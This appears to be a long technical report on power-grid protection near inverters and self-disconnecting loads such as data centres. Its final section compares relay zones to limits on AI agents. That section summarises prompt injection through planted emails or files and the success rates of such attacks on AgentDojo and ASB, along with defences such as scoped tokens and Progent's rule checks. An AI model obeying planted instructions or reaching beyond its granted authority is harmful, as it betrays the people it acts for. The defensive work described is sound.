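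If the remote current lags the local one by 30 degrees, the measured reactance falls to 7.5 ohms, inside distance zone 1. The relay then disconnects a healthy line at once, provided its reach along the resistance axis is long enough. If the remote current leads by 30 degrees, the reactance rises to 12.5 ohms, and the relay doesn't detect the fault even in distance zone 2. With a rotating generator supplying 2,500 amperes at P, the same angles would shift the reactance by only half an ohm.

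Loebel and colleagues call this the remote-feed problem. It also occurred on older grids, but the reactance error was usually brief and limited to particular layouts. Near a grid-following inverter, the error can last as long as the fault.

Some relays already correct for it by estimating the total fault current from the local negative-sequence current. That correction fails if the inverter suppresses this current. Loebel and colleagues propose adding the negative-sequence voltage to the calculation:

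I(fault) = [−V + I × (Z(line) + Z(remote))] / [Z(remote) + (1 − m) × Z(line)]

V and I are the negative-sequence voltage and current at the relay, and m is the fault's position as a fraction of the line. Because m is unknown, the relay sets it to the boundary of its distance zone, where accuracy matters most. If I is zero, V still gives an estimate. The method no longer requires knowledge of how the inverter behaves, but it does require the impedance of the grid at the far end, which changes as lines and generators go in and out of service.

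### Simulated faults beside grid-forming inverters

Researchers who test these relays usually start with settings that suit rotating generators. *Power-Swing Blocking Scheme Based on Continuous and Higher-Order Incremental Quantities* (2026), for instance, uses reaches of 80, 135 and 200 percent of the line, with trips within 5, 450 and 1,000 milliseconds respectively. The reach along the resistance axis is tuned for a synchronous generator, which an inverter replaces in some cases.

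In *Analysis and Enhancement of Incremental-Quantity-Based Distance Protection With Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026), Johansson, Xing and colleagues made that substitution on a 100-kilometre line with a 300-megawatt source. For each source, they simulated 54 faults across all three wires, one for each combination of nine locations and six fault resistances from 0 to 15 ohms. One inverter capped its current at 1.2 times its rating, and the other used a mostly inductive virtual impedance.

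Zone 1 of the conventional distance relay was set to reach 80 percent of the line. With the second inverter, the relay still picked up most of the faults at 90 and 99 percent in zone 1. These faults were all on the relay's own line, so tripping would have opened the right breakers. But if the relay can measure a fault at 99 percent as within 80 percent, nearly all the margin that protects the next station from a false trip is gone.

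Johansson and colleagues also tested a time-domain method, which works on successive samples of the wave instead of first estimating its size and angle. It calculates how much the voltage at the edge of the relay's reach has changed since before the fault. A change larger than the original voltage there indicates a fault within reach. Relays of this type usually add up the difference between the change and the original voltage, and trip when the total passes a threshold, but the right threshold varied with the inverter and the fault. The proposed version trips if the total stays above zero for about 10 milliseconds, half a cycle on a 50-hertz grid.

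With the virtual-impedance inverter, this version correctly did not trip for any simulated fault at 90 percent of the line or beyond. It detected faults of up to 15 ohms at 45 percent of the line, but only up to 8 ohms at 75 percent. With the current-capping inverter, it wrongly tripped for a 2-ohm fault beyond its reach, and both it and the conventional relay failed to detect a 10-ohm fault at the midpoint. Hitachi Energy, an equipment maker, helped pay for the work.

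Li and colleagues are more doubtful about measuring changes. A rotating generator's fault current is much larger than its load current, so the change is mostly due to the fault. An inverter's fault current is close to its load current, so much of the change comes from its controls. Even with an inductive virtual impedance, the relay elements that use these changes to find the direction and the faulted wires could fail, and Li and colleagues advise against using them directly. Both results can be right because they concern different parts of a relay. But a good distance calculation isn't enough if the relay also needs one of those elements to confirm the direction before it trips.

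### Redrawing a distance relay's boundary

A distance relay can plot each measured impedance as a point on a graph of resistance against reactance, and it trips if the point falls inside a fixed shape. Faults without resistance lie along a straight segment, and allowing for fault resistance widens the segment into a parallelogram. Engineers then adjust the shape to account for current from the far end of the line. They adjust it mostly along the resistance axis because the voltages at the two ends usually had similar angles when rotating generators supplied both.

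Taylor and Domínguez-García (2025), in *Geometry of Distance Protection*, replace that adjustment with a calculation. They model the surrounding grid, with whatever mix of generators and inverters it has, and work out every remote current the relay might face. They then find the complete shape by adding each possible effect of the fault's resistance and the remote current to each possible position on the line, an operation called a Minkowski sum.

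On a 14-bus test grid with four synchronous generators and five inverters, computing the exact shapes for eleven types of fault took about 0.9 seconds. Computing a slightly larger approximation took about a millisecond. The shape depends on the current measured during the fault, so it must be computed then, and only the approximation is fast enough for a relay that has to trip within a cycle or two. Because the shape covers the whole line, it can also include some faults beyond the far end. A relay would need a smaller shape for immediate trips.

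Shapes for different faults can overlap, and the relay then can't tell the faults apart. Taylor and Domínguez-García calculated how much negative-sequence current the inverters would have to inject to separate the shapes. In a deliberately hard case, they made every source an inverter and increased the uncertainty about each one tenfold. Injecting 0.2 times rated current from each inverter separated normal operation, one wire-to-ground fault and one wire-to-wire fault from one another. Separating all the faults of those two kinds took about 1.7 times rated current. An inverter limited to 1.2 times rated current couldn't supply that even if it delivered no power.

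These calculations use simplified sources, and Taylor and Domínguez-García say the next step is to simulate the first moments of a fault in detail. The results suggest that injected current can help a relay but can't make up for a poor model of the grid.

### Comparing the remedies

IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard for inverter plants on transmission grids, requires them to supply negative-sequence current during unbalanced faults. According to Slane and Mate, the current must be proportional to the voltage and lead it by 90 to 100 degrees, which is roughly the pattern a directional element is designed for. US plants must comply only where a state or local authority has adopted the standard. Many existing plants follow older rules, and the standard doesn't cover the first few milliseconds of a fault.

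Meeting the requirement to inject negative-sequence current uses part of the inverter's limited current. If a plant can supply 1.2 times its rated current in any wire and devotes 0.4 to negative sequence, only 0.8 is guaranteed for the positive-sequence current that supports the grid's voltage. Slane and Mate cite simulations in which the injection let relays identify the fault in some cases but not others, because the inverter had already reached its current limit.

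Line differential protection avoids most of these problems because it needs only the sum of the currents at the two ends. Suppose the grid end of a faulted line supplies 5,000 amperes and the inverter end 500. Even if the inverter's current pointed in exactly the wrong direction, the relay would calculate a differential current of 4,500 amperes, well above the 825-ampere threshold for a 30 percent slope.

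| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Line differential protection | Finds faults on the line whatever the inverter's angle | Relays at both ends and a reliable channel; no backup for neighbouring equipment |
| Required negative-sequence current | Helps existing directional and fault-type elements | Uses inverter capacity; older plants may need new controls |
| Time-domain methods | Can reduce false trips near the edge of the reach | New relays or software; results still vary with the inverter |
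| Alternative setting groups | Fit the relay to the connected grid or to an island | More studies and tests; a false status signal selects the wrong group |
| Synchronous condensers | Restore a large fault current with the familiar pattern | A large rotating machine to buy, run and maintain |

A synchronous condenser is a synchronous machine with no turbine driving it. A 2 MVA condenser at C that supplied five times its rated current would deliver 525 amperes to a fault just beyond C, and relay C would trip in about 0.36 seconds if the current stayed that high. This could protect the islanded feeder without new settings, but installing a condenser just to operate one relay is expensive. It makes more sense where the grid also needs the machine to support voltage and frequency.

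Alternative setting groups are cheaper, since many modern relays can store several. POWER Magazine's *A Phased Framework for Adaptive Protection Migration in DER-Heavy Transmission Substations* (2026) describes a four-phase move from fixed to adaptive protection, starting with an initial assessment and ending with wide-area coordination. But on the islanded feeder, a second group of overcurrent settings would have to fit into the range between only 111 and 126 amperes, so the second group would need to use voltage or a signal from another relay instead.

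Differential protection is the strongest choice for the primary relay on an important transmission line beside a large inverter plant. Backup protection is harder because it still depends largely on distance and directional elements.

Engineers disagree about whether the inverter or the relay should change. Li and colleagues want manufacturers to use an inductive virtual impedance instead of capping current directly, but they also cite research in which a more inductive setting made the inverter harder to keep stable. Johansson and colleagues note that direct capping limits the current faster, which helps protect the inverter's transistors. Engineers also disagree about how large the problem is. Li and colleagues cite two earlier simulation studies in which current limiters had little effect on distance elements, whereas Johansson and colleagues found frequent overreach.

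### Deciding when a study is out of date

NERC's option of repeating a coordination study when fault current changes by 15 percent can miss these problems. With the inverters at B and the grid connected, the fault current just beyond C rises from 2,000 amperes to about 2,084, or 4 percent, which is too little to trigger a new study. In an island, however, the same fault draws 94 percent less current than before. Checking the current's magnitude alone would also miss a change in its angle.

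It is safer to test the assumptions behind each setting. For every arrangement the operators may use, the engineer divides the smallest fault current relay C must detect by its pickup current. For a fault just beyond C, this ratio was 10 on the original feeder and is 0.63 in the island. The relay can't operate if the ratio is below 1, and it may be too slow if the ratio is only slightly above 1. The engineer also has to recheck the margin between each relay and its backup, and check whether current can now reach the relay from behind. Near an inverter plant, the study should cover the angles that the directional and distance elements use.

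Engineers have reason enough to repeat these checks, even if the last study is recent, when a new plant connects, a rotating generator closes, or part of the grid gets permission to run as an island. The same is true when an inverter's control software changes, because the change can alter the inverter's fault current without appearing on the one-line diagram.

The accuracy of revised relay settings depends on how well the inverters are modeled. Slane and Mate explain that manufacturers keep their control designs private and usually supply a compiled file that calculates the plant's current. Each plant may use a different control method, and the model often treats a whole plant as one generator even though some of its inverters may trip while others stay on. Slane and Mate consider accurate models the most pressing need.

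Engineers can check the model against recordings from real faults. If the model gives a directional angle of −92 degrees and the relay recorded −150, they should reopen the study even if the relay happened to trip correctly.

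## Coordinating equipment that disconnects itself

Power plants, factories and data centres have their own protection, which disconnects them from the grid to keep their equipment safe or running. A solar inverter shuts down before high voltage can destroy its transistors. A data centre switches to batteries and diesel generators before a voltage dip can crash its servers. Each device disconnects only what its owner controls, so none exceeds its authority.

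Equipment that disconnects itself is dangerous when many devices act at once. A short circuit sends a very large current through only a few relays, but it lowers the voltage across a wide area, and every device there measures the dip within milliseconds. Engineers give relays different delays so that one acts while the others wait. Nobody sets such an order for devices that belong to a hundred separate owners, who may have bought similar equipment and kept the manufacturer's settings.

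Suppose a region has 100 data centres that use 30 megawatts each. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of disconnecting during a voltage dip, the average loss would be 30 megawatts of demand, and the chance of losing more than five sites would be about 1 in 2,000. If all 100 have the same threshold and the dip crosses it, the grid loses 3,000 megawatts of demand. Operators hold reserves for the sudden loss of a very large power station, but they may not have planned for a hundred small sites disconnecting at once.

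### Solar plants during the Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath high-voltage lines in southern California and caused a series of short circuits. Relays cleared one of them, on a 500-kilovolt line, in less than three cycles. About 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped, although clearing the fault had not disconnected any of the plants.

NERC's investigation found two main causes. Inverters producing roughly 700 megawatts tripped because they calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.87 hertz. The fault had distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters estimated the frequency from too short a section of it and tripped without waiting for another reading. Most of the other lost generation came from inverters that stopped supplying current when the voltage left their normal range, and then took time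 to return to full output.

The event caused no blackout, but it showed that a fault cleared correctly in a twentieth of a second could disconnect as much generation as a large power station supplies. The inverters' manufacturer dealt with the false frequency readings by adding a delay of several seconds before the inverters trip.

### Small generators in Britain

Lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London at 16:52 on 9 August 2019, and the line's relays cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second. Britain lost roughly 1,130 megawatts of generation within about a second. The Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts when its control system became unstable, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244, and small generators on local networks lost the remaining 150.

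Those small generators had loss-of-mains protection, which disconnects a generator if it appears to be supplying an accidental island. Some of these devices trip when the timing of the voltage wave suddenly shifts, as it did when lightning struck. Others trip when the frequency changes too quickly, and many had a limit of only 0.125 hertz per second. The loss of the larger plants made the frequency fall faster than that, disconnecting about another 350 megawatts of generation.

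The total loss had now reached about 1,480 megawatts, while the grid operator held reserves for a loss of 1,000. The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz and began to recover. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 megawatts. At 48.8 hertz, load-shedding relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, who had power again within 45 minutes. Some trains had also shut themselves down because of the low frequency, and many couldn't restart until a technician arrived.

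A rapid fall in frequency can mean that a generator is on an island, a small section cut off from the main grid, and should disconnect. It can also mean that the whole country is short of power, in which case disconnecting makes the shortage worse. A device that measures only the frequency at its own terminals can't reliably distinguish the two. Britain afterwards sped up a programme to raise the rate of frequency change that triggers disconnection to 1 hertz per second, add a half-second delay and remove the protection that responded to shifts in timing. The change makes false trips less likely, but generators may take longer to disconnect when they really are on an island.

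### Data centres that counted voltage dips

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and left a lasting fault. Automatic reclosing at the two ends kept trying to restore the line, which led to six successive faults in 82 seconds, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*. The relays cleared each fault properly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but every attempt cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

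About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid when the data centres' own controls moved them to backup power. No utility equipment had disconnected them. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70.

A data centre normally gets through a short dip on an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that takes over at once and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some of these systems also count the dips. In NERC's example, the data centre switches to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. Six faults in 82 seconds must include at least three within a minute, so the reclosing would have reached that limit.

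Both settings are reasonable by themselves. Reclosing often restores a line without a crew, and repeated dips are a fair sign that a data centre's supply is about to fail. The utility didn't own the counters, so it had no reason to study them when it chose the number of reclosing attempts.

Losing so much demand raised the frequency to a peak of 60.047 hertz. It also raised the voltage to a peak of 107 percent of normal, because less power was flowing through the lines, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. NERC did not consider either level dangerous. It was concerned about future events, because planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale.

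### Overvoltage trips in Spain and Portugal

When the first breaker on a feeder opens, it interrupts the fault current, so the upstream relays no longer need to trip. The generator disconnections in Spain on 28 April 2025 had the opposite effect, with each one making further disconnections more likely.

Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts that day. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had died down and the 400-kilovolt network was below 420 kilovolts. The losses in the table come from POWER's summary of the final report that ENTSO-E's expert panel published in March 2026.

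| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several regions | 928 MW |

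Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Spanish rules required them to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, not in response to the voltage. A plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power, so reducing output by 500 megawatts removes about 100 megavars of absorption. A plant that disconnects absorbs none, so each disconnection raised the voltage and pushed more equipment towards its overvoltage limit. Rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, were also tripping.

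By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and both grids collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power.

Load-shedding relays operated as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They were designed mainly for generation shortages, which lower the frequency, but the main problem here was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further. The panel's simulations also indicate that heavier spinning machines alone would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

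Some generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But the panel couldn't establish why most of the plants in the last two rows of the table tripped, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Even correct settings might not have been enough. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. That left at most 5 kilovolts between the highest voltage allowed on the network and the level at which generators could disconnect.

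In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment that absorbs reactive power would have prevented the cascade. Some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, were available, but operators had to switch them in by hand and ran out of time.

### Virginia again, on a larger scale

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. The local utility, Dominion Energy, suspected that badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presented PJM's findings and a preliminary timeline from Dominion.

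| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end recloses in turn and trips again |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time, trips and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two shunt reactors connect to lower the voltage |

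First-day reports put the loss at more than 3,000 megawatts. Dominion later measured a 3,869-megawatt fall in its area's demand, from 17,448 to 13,579, and in November PJM (2026) put the transfer at nearly 3,900 megawatts. The two waves in the timeline add up to 4,069 megawatts, so the figures for the separate waves are probably less exact than the total. The event was the largest of its kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of either the 2024 event or a similar one in February 2025.

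The relays had cleared the original fault and every reclosing attempt within two to three cycles, with no misoperation or stuck breaker. The grid's protection was dependable, secure and selective, yet the region still lost almost 4 percent of PJM's total demand.

PJM thought the transfer was probably due to how the data centres handled abnormal voltage. The timing also fits the counters that NERC described in 2024. By 07:56:30 the line had faulted four times in 21 seconds, and the first wave of transfers came three seconds later. As of August, neither PJM nor Dominion had confirmed which settings inside the data centres were responsible.

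The second wave is harder to explain. PJM attributes it to the high voltage that followed the first wave. If so, the data centres that disconnected first caused others to disconnect, much as generators did in Spain. But the second wave also came ten seconds after the line's last failed reclosing, so another set of voltage dips could have contributed. Faster voltage control would help if high voltage was the cause, while a problem with the counters would require changing the data centres' settings or the utility's reclosing.

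The frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes NERC allows. The customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

### A duty to stay connected

A ride-through rule specifies when equipment must stay connected. Engineers usually write the rule as a curve of voltage against time, and the owner's protection may disconnect the equipment only outside that curve. The table gives a simplified, hypothetical version.

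| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time the equipment must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 50–90% | 3 seconds |
| 25–50% | 1 second |
| Below 25% | 0.15 seconds |

The time that equipment must stay connected at low voltage has to be longer than the grid's relays and breakers normally take to clear a fault. In Virginia in 2024, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds, so under this curve the data centres would have had to stay connected. They would also have had to stay connected when the voltage then rose to 107 percent.

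A data centre could still comply with every row of the table and disconnect after the third voltage dip. The rule has to cover repeated disturbances as well as single ones, and also how the equipment measures them, because an inverter that miscalculates the frequency, as happened in 2016, can disconnect when the real frequency is well within the permitted range.

Staying connected can mean different things for different equipment. A data centre's batteries may carry the servers during the dip, provided the building starts drawing power from the grid again soon afterwards. NERC's draft white paper on large loads, which Wharton describes, proposes minimum requirements for both ride-through and recovery after a fault. Demand that returns very suddenly could cause another disturbance, so regulators are also considering limits on how fast it may come back.

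Ride-through also has an upper limit. Equipment must still disconnect for a fault inside its own protection zone, and a generator that stays connected too long may keep an accidental island energized. An owner therefore can't simply switch the protection off, although these risks don't justify tripping on every dip.

### When owners fear damage

An owner has to set protection slow enough to satisfy the ride-through curve and fast enough to prevent damage. If an inverter can withstand 115 percent voltage for two seconds and the curve requires it to stay connected for one, the owner can set the trip at 1.5 seconds. If the inverter can withstand that voltage for only half a second, no setting meets both requirements. The owner must then replace the inverter, get an exemption or risk damage.

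Offshore wind farms show how repeated voltage dips can create this problem. Many send their power ashore through a direct-current link. When the voltage on land falls, the link can't deliver all of it, so a device called a DC chopper turns the surplus into heat in a resistor. If a 1,000-megawatt link can deliver only a quarter of its power for 0.3 seconds, the chopper has to absorb 225 megajoules. Four such dips within ten seconds would bring the total to 900 megajoules, with little time for the resistor to cool.

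For data centres, the risk to equipment is harder to separate from the owner's preference for an undisturbed supply. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the 2026 event that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. He was speaking for the grid, which suffers when data centres disconnect, but the owner bears the loss if a server fails because the building stayed connected.

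One owner has little reason to accept that risk alone. If 99 of the 100 data centres in the earlier example disconnect, the last one can't hold the grid steady with its 30 megawatts, and it is exposed to the high voltage that results. A common rule removes much of this problem because each owner can expect the others to stay connected too. PJM tried voluntary guidelines for inverter-based generation in 2019, and it is now asking for binding requirements for data centres.

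### Ride-through rules in late 2026

Federal regulators approved PRC-029-1, NERC's ride-through standard for inverter-based generation, in July 2025. The standard allows exemptions for older plants whose hardware can't meet its requirements. By July 2026, NERC was drafting a further exception in PRC-029-2 for plants connected through certain direct-current links. Mali and Davis (2026) explain in *Reliability Compliance Update* that these plants would not have to meet some requirements for repeated voltage disturbances within a rolling ten-second window, because a DC chopper can absorb only a limited amount of heat. To qualify, their equipment would still need a minimum capability.

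Data centres had no equivalent national standard. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit, by the end of the year, the first enforceable standards for computational loads, which are large users such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The proposed standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

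This first phase doesn't set a minimum ride-through requirement, so it won't oblige a data centre to stay connected. PJM said in August that the standards would cover connection requirements and the data planners need to model how a site trips and recovers. That should help planners anticipate a loss like the one in July. PJM expected NERC to add ride-through requirements in 2027.

PJM has moved faster in its own region. It proposed voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for large computational loads on 8 September (Egan and Choi, 2026) and filed a proposal with FERC on 16 November. Texas has its own standard. Alan Cooper, chief executive of the vendor ON.energy, wrote in November that the first facilities built to it were about to come online (*Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, 2026). He argues for firm rules, which could also benefit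 his company.

Ride-through requirements are hardest to apply to existing sites. PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), would require an existing facility that grew to 50 megawatts or more after 1 November 2026 to comply as part of the expansion. It put facilities that had already started a connection study or signed an agreement by that date in a separate transitional category. David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, had argued in August that the requirements need to be in place before the load connects, but several thousand megawatts had already connected in northern Virginia.

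## Dividing an AI system's authority into zones

Engineers can confine a relay to its protection zone because they choose what it measures and which breakers it can open. An AI agent that logs in with an administrator's password can do anything the administrator can. To give the agent a zone, a company has to decide what the agent may observe, which actions it may take and on which systems. Something outside the agent then has to enforce those limits.

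No scholarly work appears to map protection zones onto the authority of AI agents. The closest is *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes how AI agents could help run energy systems and argues that engineers should set an agent's autonomy "like a protection setting", but doesn't divide that autonomy into zones. *Looking Forward* (2025) mentions power grids as a well-studied case of cascading failure and recommends redundancy to isolate faults in AI systems.

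Some researchers have made the comparison in the other direction, treating grid protection as a job for software agents. *Multi-agent based protection system for distribution system with DG* (2013) proposes agents that protect a local grid, where neighbouring agents cover overlapping areas. *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (2019) models relays as learning agents, each with a primary and a backup region. The Stability Engineering Institute's *Progressive Cognitive Circuit Breaker*, an undated and self-published note, instead gives AI agents protection domains modelled on the grid's, but it offers no evidence and doesn't cover overlap.

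The comparison in this table is therefore an untested analogy.

| Relay | What it determines | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage transformers | What it can observe | The logs and systems it may read |
| Wiring to particular breakers | What it can disconnect | The actions it may take and the machines it may take them on |
| Settings | When it acts without asking | The conditions under which it needs no approval |
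| Engineers who wire and set it | Who controls the limits | A separate system that holds the passwords and checks every request |

The last row is the hardest to reproduce. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain-language limits in an agent's instructions aren't reliable enough on their own, though many companies would find them the easiest kind to set. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). A relay has no equivalent weakness, because no pattern of current can make it open a breaker it isn't wired to.

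### Three agents and a shared gateway

In an invented example, a company divides its network into three segments: an office with 400 computers, a factory with 60 machine controllers, and 20 payment servers at a hosting company. Each segment has its own AI agent to defend it. The agent reads the segment's logs and may disconnect any machine in the segment that seems to be under attack, along with any others in the segment that exchanged files with that machine in the past hour.

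The agents can't disconnect anything directly. They send requests to a control server, which holds the passwords for the network switches. The control server rejects any request from the office agent to disconnect a payment server.

A gateway computer passes production orders from the office to the factory and stores the recipes that the controllers follow. If the gateway were in neither zone, an attacker could take it over and no agent would have the authority to shut it down. The company therefore puts it in both zones, so both agents read its log and either can shut it down.

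This overlap has a drawback, much as it does at a circuit breaker between two busbars. Suppose the gateway has exchanged files with 30 office computers and 12 controllers in the past hour. An attack on the gateway then disconnects all 43 machines, including the gateway, even if it hasn't spread. If the gateway belonged only to the office zone, only 31 machines would be disconnected and the controllers would keep running.

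False alarms also add up, as they do when either of two relays can trip a breaker. If each agent wrongly shuts the gateway down twice a year, the company has up to four unnecessary shutdowns. In return, the second agent should catch some attacks that the first misses. But two agents that run on the same AI model and read the same log may well miss the same attacks, in which case the second adds little protection.

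If the company tried to save money on the overlap, it would create the same kind of blind spot that the tie breaker with one current transformer had. Suppose only the office agent reads the gateway's log, and it may close only the gateway's connection to the office. The factory agent monitors the controllers and treats messages from the gateway as ordinary orders. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the office agent detects the attack and closes the connection to the office, but the gateway can still send harmful commands to all 60 controllers.

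| Arrangement | If an attacker takes over the gateway | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in neither zone | No agent can shut it down | Both segments stay exposed |
| Office agent reads the log and closes the office connection | The factory stays exposed | A blind spot |
| Office agent may close both connections | One agent can stop the attack | Its false alarms also cut the controllers off from their recipes |
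| Gateway in both zones | Either agent can stop the attack | More unnecessary shutdowns, and more machines lost in each response |

The office agent could instead warn the factory agent when it closes its connection, as a substation sends a transfer trip. The order in which the agents act would then matter too.

A second blind spot is employees' accounts, which are in no zone because the company drew its zones around machines. Suppose an attacker copies an employee's login session from an office laptop and uses it from another computer to reach the payment servers. The office agent disconnects the laptop, but the copied session still works. The payment agent sees a valid login and does nothing.

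*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents inherit the connections of the systems they work in, so anyone trying to contain an agent has to consider the surrounding network. If the office agent may run commands on a server that sends software updates to the factory, the agent's real zone includes the factory, even if the diagram doesn't show it.

### Proving whom an agent acts for

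The control server has to identify the agent making a request, and who authorised that agent, before it can apply any limit. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use for logins and permissions. For instance, a calendar service can use OAuth to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline.

In the example, the company's security manager first logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about her. She then registers the office agent, which gets its own identity token. That token can list the agent's known limitations. Finally, she signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. When the agent asks to disconnect a laptop, the control server checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permitted actions.

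The simpler alternative is impersonation, in which the agent uses the manager's login. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over such an agent gains access to everything her login allows. Giving the agent a separate identity also lets the manager revoke its access without losing her own, as OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization*, the documentation for a permission system, points out. But a valid token shows only that someone granted the authority, not whether the laptop is infected or whether the manager was right to give the agent so much power.

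Standards for this work are at an early stage for AI agents, whereas relay owners have mandatory standards for much of it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback as it publishes new material (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

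### Writing the limits as rules

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can access. "Stop malware from spreading in the office" describes a task, while a list of 400 computers describes resources. They recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can check a list without interpreting anything. Even if an attacker tricks the agent, the agent can't reach a machine that isn't on the list.

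Such lists can become very long, and a company has to rewrite them for each system. They also work poorly for open-ended tasks. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate a plain request into formal rules, which a person then reviews, but they leave the question of how reliably a model can do this to future work. The agent could also ask for approval in unusual cases, but if it asks too often, people start to approve requests without reading them.

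The principle behind these limits is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It becomes harder to apply when one agent starts another. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe a system that narrows permissions at every step:

new agent's scope ⊆ administrator's grant to that agent ∩ scope of the agent that started it

Suppose the administrator lets an investigating agent read every log in the company but disconnect nothing. If the office agent starts the investigating agent, it can read only the logs the office agent can read, and it still can't disconnect anything. Neither agent can gain authority by passing work to the other.

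Capability-based access is another way to apply least privilege. A capability is a token that nobody can forge and that gives its holder a specific power, such as disconnecting laptop 112 before noon. The agent needs no general password, and the control server needn't search a long list of permissions. But anyone who obtains the token may be able to use it, unless it works only for one agent. In the system that Zhan and colleagues describe, agents hold no credentials for the devices they control. A separate program on each site holds the credentials and checks each request again just before carrying it out.

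### Checking every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar check between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on how the agent may use it. For the office agent, one rule could allow the "disconnect" tool for any computer on the office list, and another could forbid it for the payroll computer. Progent applies prohibitions first and blocks any request that matches no rule. When it blocks a request, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

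Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could try to influence those changes. A separate program, called a solver, therefore compares the old and new rules by strict logic. If A(P) is the set of actions that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new ones allow, a change takes effect automatically only if:

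A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the office agent traces an attack to laptop 112, a change limiting its authority to disconnecting that laptop takes effect at once, but a change that extends that authority to a factory controller needs approval, however convincing the model's reason.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and similar tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Agents running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 39.9 percent of cases without a defence and in 1.0 percent with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of the changes were expansions that needed approval.

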